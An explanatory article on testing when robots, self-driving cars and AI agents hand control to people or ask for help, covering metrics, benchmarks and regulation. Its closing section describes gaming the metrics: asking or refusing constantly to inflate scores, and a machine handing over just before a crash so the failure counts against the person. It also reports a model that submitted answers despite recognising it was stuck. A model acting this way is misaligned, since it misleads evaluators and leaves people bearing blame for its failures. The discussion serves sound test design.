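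Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. San Francisco's agencies want companies to prepare emergency plans scaled to their fleets and to update them as the fleets grow. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state can now restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. To set a sensible limit, officials would need to know how often the cars request help on a normal day and when traffic lights fail.

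## How can handing back control be tested?

A test has to measure several things in the same situations, because a machine can easily do well on one by doing badly on another. It should measure how many of the needed handover requests the machine makes, how many needless ones it makes, how much time each request leaves the person, how well the person then does, and what happens if nobody answers. The total number of requests a fleet of cars makes would help officials plan for a busy day, but it wouldn't show whether the cars ask at the right moments.

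### Ten invented episodes

Suppose a kitchen robot attempts ten tasks, and an all-knowing tester can record how the robot would have done on each task alone and how a person would have done if the robot had asked for help.

| Episode | Robot's estimated risk | Robot alone | Person after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Fails | Succeeds |
| 2 | 70% | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | 60% | Succeeds | Succeeds |
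| 4 | 50% | Fails | Succeeds |
| 5 | 40% | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 6 | 30% | Succeeds | Fails |
| 7 | 20% | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 8 | 15% | Fails | Succeeds |
| 9 | 10% | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 10 | 5% | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A request is needed if the robot would have failed alone. A robot that asks whenever its estimated risk is above 45% asks in episodes 1 to 4. Three of those four requests are needed, so its precision is 75%. It makes three of the four needed requests and misses episode 8, so its recall is also 75%. Lowering the threshold to 12% makes it ask in eight episodes, which raises recall to 100% and lowers precision to 50%.

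A risk-coverage curve describes the tasks the robot keeps. Coverage is the share of tasks it does alone, and risk is the share of those that fail. If the robot never asks for help, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. With the 45% threshold, coverage is 60% and risk is about 17%. With the 12% threshold, coverage is 20% and risk is zero. The curve lets a tester compare two robots without first agreeing on a threshold, but it doesn't measure the person's help, so it looks the same whether that help is good or useless.

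Task success alone is misleading. The robot succeeds six times without help and eight times with the 45% threshold. It would also succeed eight times if it asked in all ten episodes, because the person would rescue episode 8 but spoil episode 6. The number of requests alone is also misleading. A robot that asked only in episodes 5, 7, 9 and 10 would make four requests, as many as with the 45% threshold, but would still fail four times.

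A request that comes too late also counts fully toward precision and recall. Suppose the person failed in episode 2 because the robot asked one second before it dropped a pan. If the tester counts only requests that leave the person at least five seconds, recall falls from 75% to 50%.

The tester should then repeat the episodes with nobody answering. The robot passes if it puts the pan down and waits, but not if it waits with the pan tilted over the stove.

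### The outcome nobody saw

Real testers can't fill in the whole table, because once a person takes over, nobody sees what the machine would have done. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes a Tesla user: "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

A human intervention is weak evidence that the robot needed help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

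*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of deferring a case as the person's result minus the machine's. In the invented episodes, the effect is +1 in episodes 1 and 4 and zero in episodes 2 and 3, so the four requests gain an average of half a success each. Asking in all ten episodes would gain only 0.2 per request. A company that moderates online posts can measure the effect directly, because its program can classify a post in the background while a moderator decides. A robot can't measure it this way when it hands over a physical task such as lifting a cup, because it can't attempt the lift in the background.

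The nearest equivalent for a car is silent operation, in which a person drives while the software runs in the background and logs when it would have asked for help. This safely shows how often the car would ask, and how long before roadworks it would do so, but not whether it would have coped. Like the demonstrations in behaviour cloning, recorded drives leave out the situations that the software would get itself into, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), deviations that look harmless over four seconds can build up to serious failures over several minutes.

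In simulation replay, the software carries on from the moment of the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for takeovers during more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. The simulator started the software from the car's position and speed at the takeover and gave it the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car then overlapped with another road user, the engineers replaced that road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions.

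More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 real ones in the same data. Five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated, so the record would have looked much better without the simulations. But Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative rather than definitive, and their model gave each road user a single fixed response, although real drivers vary. A simulator for a robot arm would also have to model the friction and weight of each object accurately.

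Testers can also cancel some requests at random to see how many were needed. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe and Gangrade, 2023) treats the unseen outcomes as missing data. It shows that testers can estimate how a classifier would have done without abstaining if its abstentions are partly random and the test data are independent of the training data. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 requests and a program cancels 50 at random, so that the robot carries on alone. If the robot fails in 30 of those 50 cases, about 60% of all its requests were needed, give or take 14 percentage points.

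Random abstention is fine for sorting cups but not for a car approaching roadworks, and Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical for systems that defer to people. They propose instead comparing cases just below the threshold for asking, which the robot handled, with cases just above it, which went to a person. If the robot succeeds in 60% of the cases just below and the person in 85% of those just above, asking raises the success rate by 25 percentage points at the threshold. The robot should then probably ask a little more often, unless requests are burdensome. The method works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold, and it can't measure the effect of asking in cases far from it.

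### HiL-Bench

Tests of software agents avoid much of this difficulty, because a tester can remove a fact from a task and make sure the agent can't work it out. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. In each task, annotators left out, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a language model that played the part of a person and supplied a missing fact only when asked about that fact.

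Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description.

The four main models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for missing facts. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked, and its questions covered 18% of the missing facts. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

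To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues use the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing facts has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives it an F1 score of 14.5%.

They also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on a reward based on this score. The model received 0.3 for each useful question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received an additional reward equal to the share of missing facts it had asked about. Precision, recall and the number of tasks solved all rose on new tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software engineering, and vice versa. However, this reward encourages the model to ask even when a question is unlikely to help. If four facts are missing,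 finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding one.

Newer models score much higher than those in the paper. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38%, up from 24% in the paper, so changes in how the test is run may explain some of the improvement.

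HiL-Bench's design carries over to robots better than its scores do. A tester can avoid telling a robot which of two bowls the user wants, then see whether it asks when it opens the cupboard and finds both. But every HiL-Bench task leaves out information the agent needs, so the agent never gets a task it should complete without asking. The simulated person replies at once with the correct fact, and the code doesn't change while the agent waits. Trinh and colleagues also chose tasks that leading models could already solve, so we can learn little from the test about whether an agent recognises that it lacks a skill.

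### Robot failures with known causes

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) describes a test closer to the problems a robot faces. The researchers caused failures in a simulated arm, for example by weakening its grip or making an object heavier, and had vision-language models either name the cause or ask a person. Because the researchers knew each cause, they could calculate when asking was worthwhile. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one carried 10 more, and a question carried 3. The simulated person named the right cause 80% of the time. With these penalties, a robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is 10, it should never ask.

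None of the six small open models adjusted its behaviour to the penalty for asking a question. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 or 10. The models' apparent caution also depended on the layout of the prompt. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested for this, the models chose "cannot be determined" in 78% to 100% of cases when it was the last option, but in 6% or less when it was the first. A tester who tried only one layout could have mistaken the effect of option order for a judgement about the evidence.

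Some requests were needless because the robot could have found the answer in its own sensor data. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from force data, but no classifier that used camera images got above 55%.

The value of a request also depended on how well the robot understood the reply. After asking, four models named the right cause in 70% to 81% of cases, close to the person's own 80%. But when the person said something like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers" instead of using the wording of the answer list, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. Tests in which the person replies in the list's wording can therefore make asking look more useful than it is.

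### Faults, limits and unresponsive drivers

Inspectors can also cause faults in a real car. The annexes to UN Regulation No. 157 require the approval authority to imitate a failure by sending false signals to or from at least one component. On the test track, inspectors may also bring the car to the limits of its operational design domain. They then check the takeover requests, including those for an absent or unbuckled driver, and the minimal risk manoeuvre that follows if nobody responds.

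The authority chooses the speeds and other details of each test, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to pass. One test checks for overreaction, because a car must not brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch.

However, the authority is not allowed to simulate failures in several components at once. This makes the results easier to interpret, but serious accidents often have several causes, as the Uber crash in Tempe did. For other difficult situations, such as faded lane markings or a police officer directing traffic, the authority may accept simulations or documents instead of a physical test.

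A test driver who sits still can show that the car stops by itself, but can't show how ordinary drivers react, especially when the car gives no warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator test without a warning. The car overtakes other vehicles while traffic approaches, fails to detect a motorcyclist, and will hit the motorcyclist unless the participant steps in. The motorcyclist's position varies between trials, so participants can't learn where to expect the danger.

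Researchers have hardly tested whether people behave the same way in a simulator as on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of research on the differences between simulated and real tests, found 107 studies that compared sensor data or perception, but only one that compared human behaviour. This gap matters because the new UN rules accept evidence from simulation. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a framework for judging how credible a simulation is.

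Once a car is in use, an event recorder can show the exchanges between the system and the driver. UN Regulation No. 157 requires one, and the driver can't switch the system on unless the recorder is working. But the recorder has no entry for a request the car should have made and didn't, so investigators also have to look for crashes and takeovers that happened without a prior request.

### Counting disengagements

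California used to collect a simpler record. From 2014, it required companies testing automated cars there to report each year how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Dividing the miles driven by the number of these disengagements gives an unreliable score, because a company can improve it by choosing easy roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in, which makes testing more dangerous. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

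California dropped this reporting requirement in the rules it adopted in April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes many uninformative takeovers, but it may also exclude those where the car confidently misread roadworks without malfunctioning.

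Disengagement counts can still be useful within one company. If the roads and the drivers' instructions stay the same, a sudden rise after a software update is a warning. Each disengagement also gives engineers a situation to replay.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 needed handovers. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ independent trials would be

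$$0.9999^n,$$

which falls to 5% when $n$ is about 30,000. The company therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a miss to make its claim with 95% confidence. If it sees one miss, it needs about 47,000.

Only situations that call for a handover count as trials. If one arises every 1,000 miles, encountering 30,000 takes 30 million miles of driving. All the companies with California testing permits together drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Running 30,000 trials on a test track would take 300 days at 100 trials a day.

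The trials must also resemble the situations the cars will meet, and they must be independent. Running the same 30 roadworks 1,000 times each is closer to 30 trials than to 30,000. A simulator can produce far more variety, but its results hold only as far as the simulator is accurate. Strictly, the count of trials also starts again after any software update that changes when the car asks a human to take over.

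Testing the people takes fewer trials, though more than most studies have run. In the earlier example with three options, people had to fail less than 2% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 149 handovers, each to a different driver, without a failure. The Delft simulator study had 57 drivers, none of whom crashed. That shows, with the same confidence, only that at most about 5% of such drivers would crash at least once in nine takeovers.

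### Gaming the score

An agent can easily get perfect recall by asking constantly. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 instructions that should be declined to test models that plan a robot's actions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 16.5% of them, and up to 93.6% when the researchers changed the prompt or added examples. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so this result needs to be reported alongside a test with instructions that the robot should carry out.

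Combining precision and recall into an F1 score doesn't always solve the problem. In the ten invented episodes, always asking has a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 57%. A robot that asks only in episodes 1 to 3 gets the same score. Always asking scores this high because the robot needs help in four of the ten episodes. If it needed help in only 2% of episodes, always asking would have an F1 score of 4%. A test made up mostly of hard cases therefore gives too high a score to a machine that asks all the time.

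Other scores can encourage a designer to make a robot ask for help less. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. If each invented episode counts as one step, a robot that never asks scores 0.60, while one that asks in episodes 1 to 4 scores 0.80/1.4 = 0.57. A designer who maximised this score would choose the robot that never asks, although it fails twice as often.

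A machine could also hand over control just before a crash, so that the failure counts as the person's. Testers can prevent this by counting any failure soon after a handover request as the machine's, unless the person had enough time to respond.

A total that includes a penalty for every failure, request and stop is harder to game. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a failure and 2 for a request, the invented robot's total is 400 if it never asks, 220 if it always asks and 208 if it asks in episodes 1 to 4. The manufacturer shouldn't set these penalties, because it could make almost any machine look good by choosing them after seeing the results.
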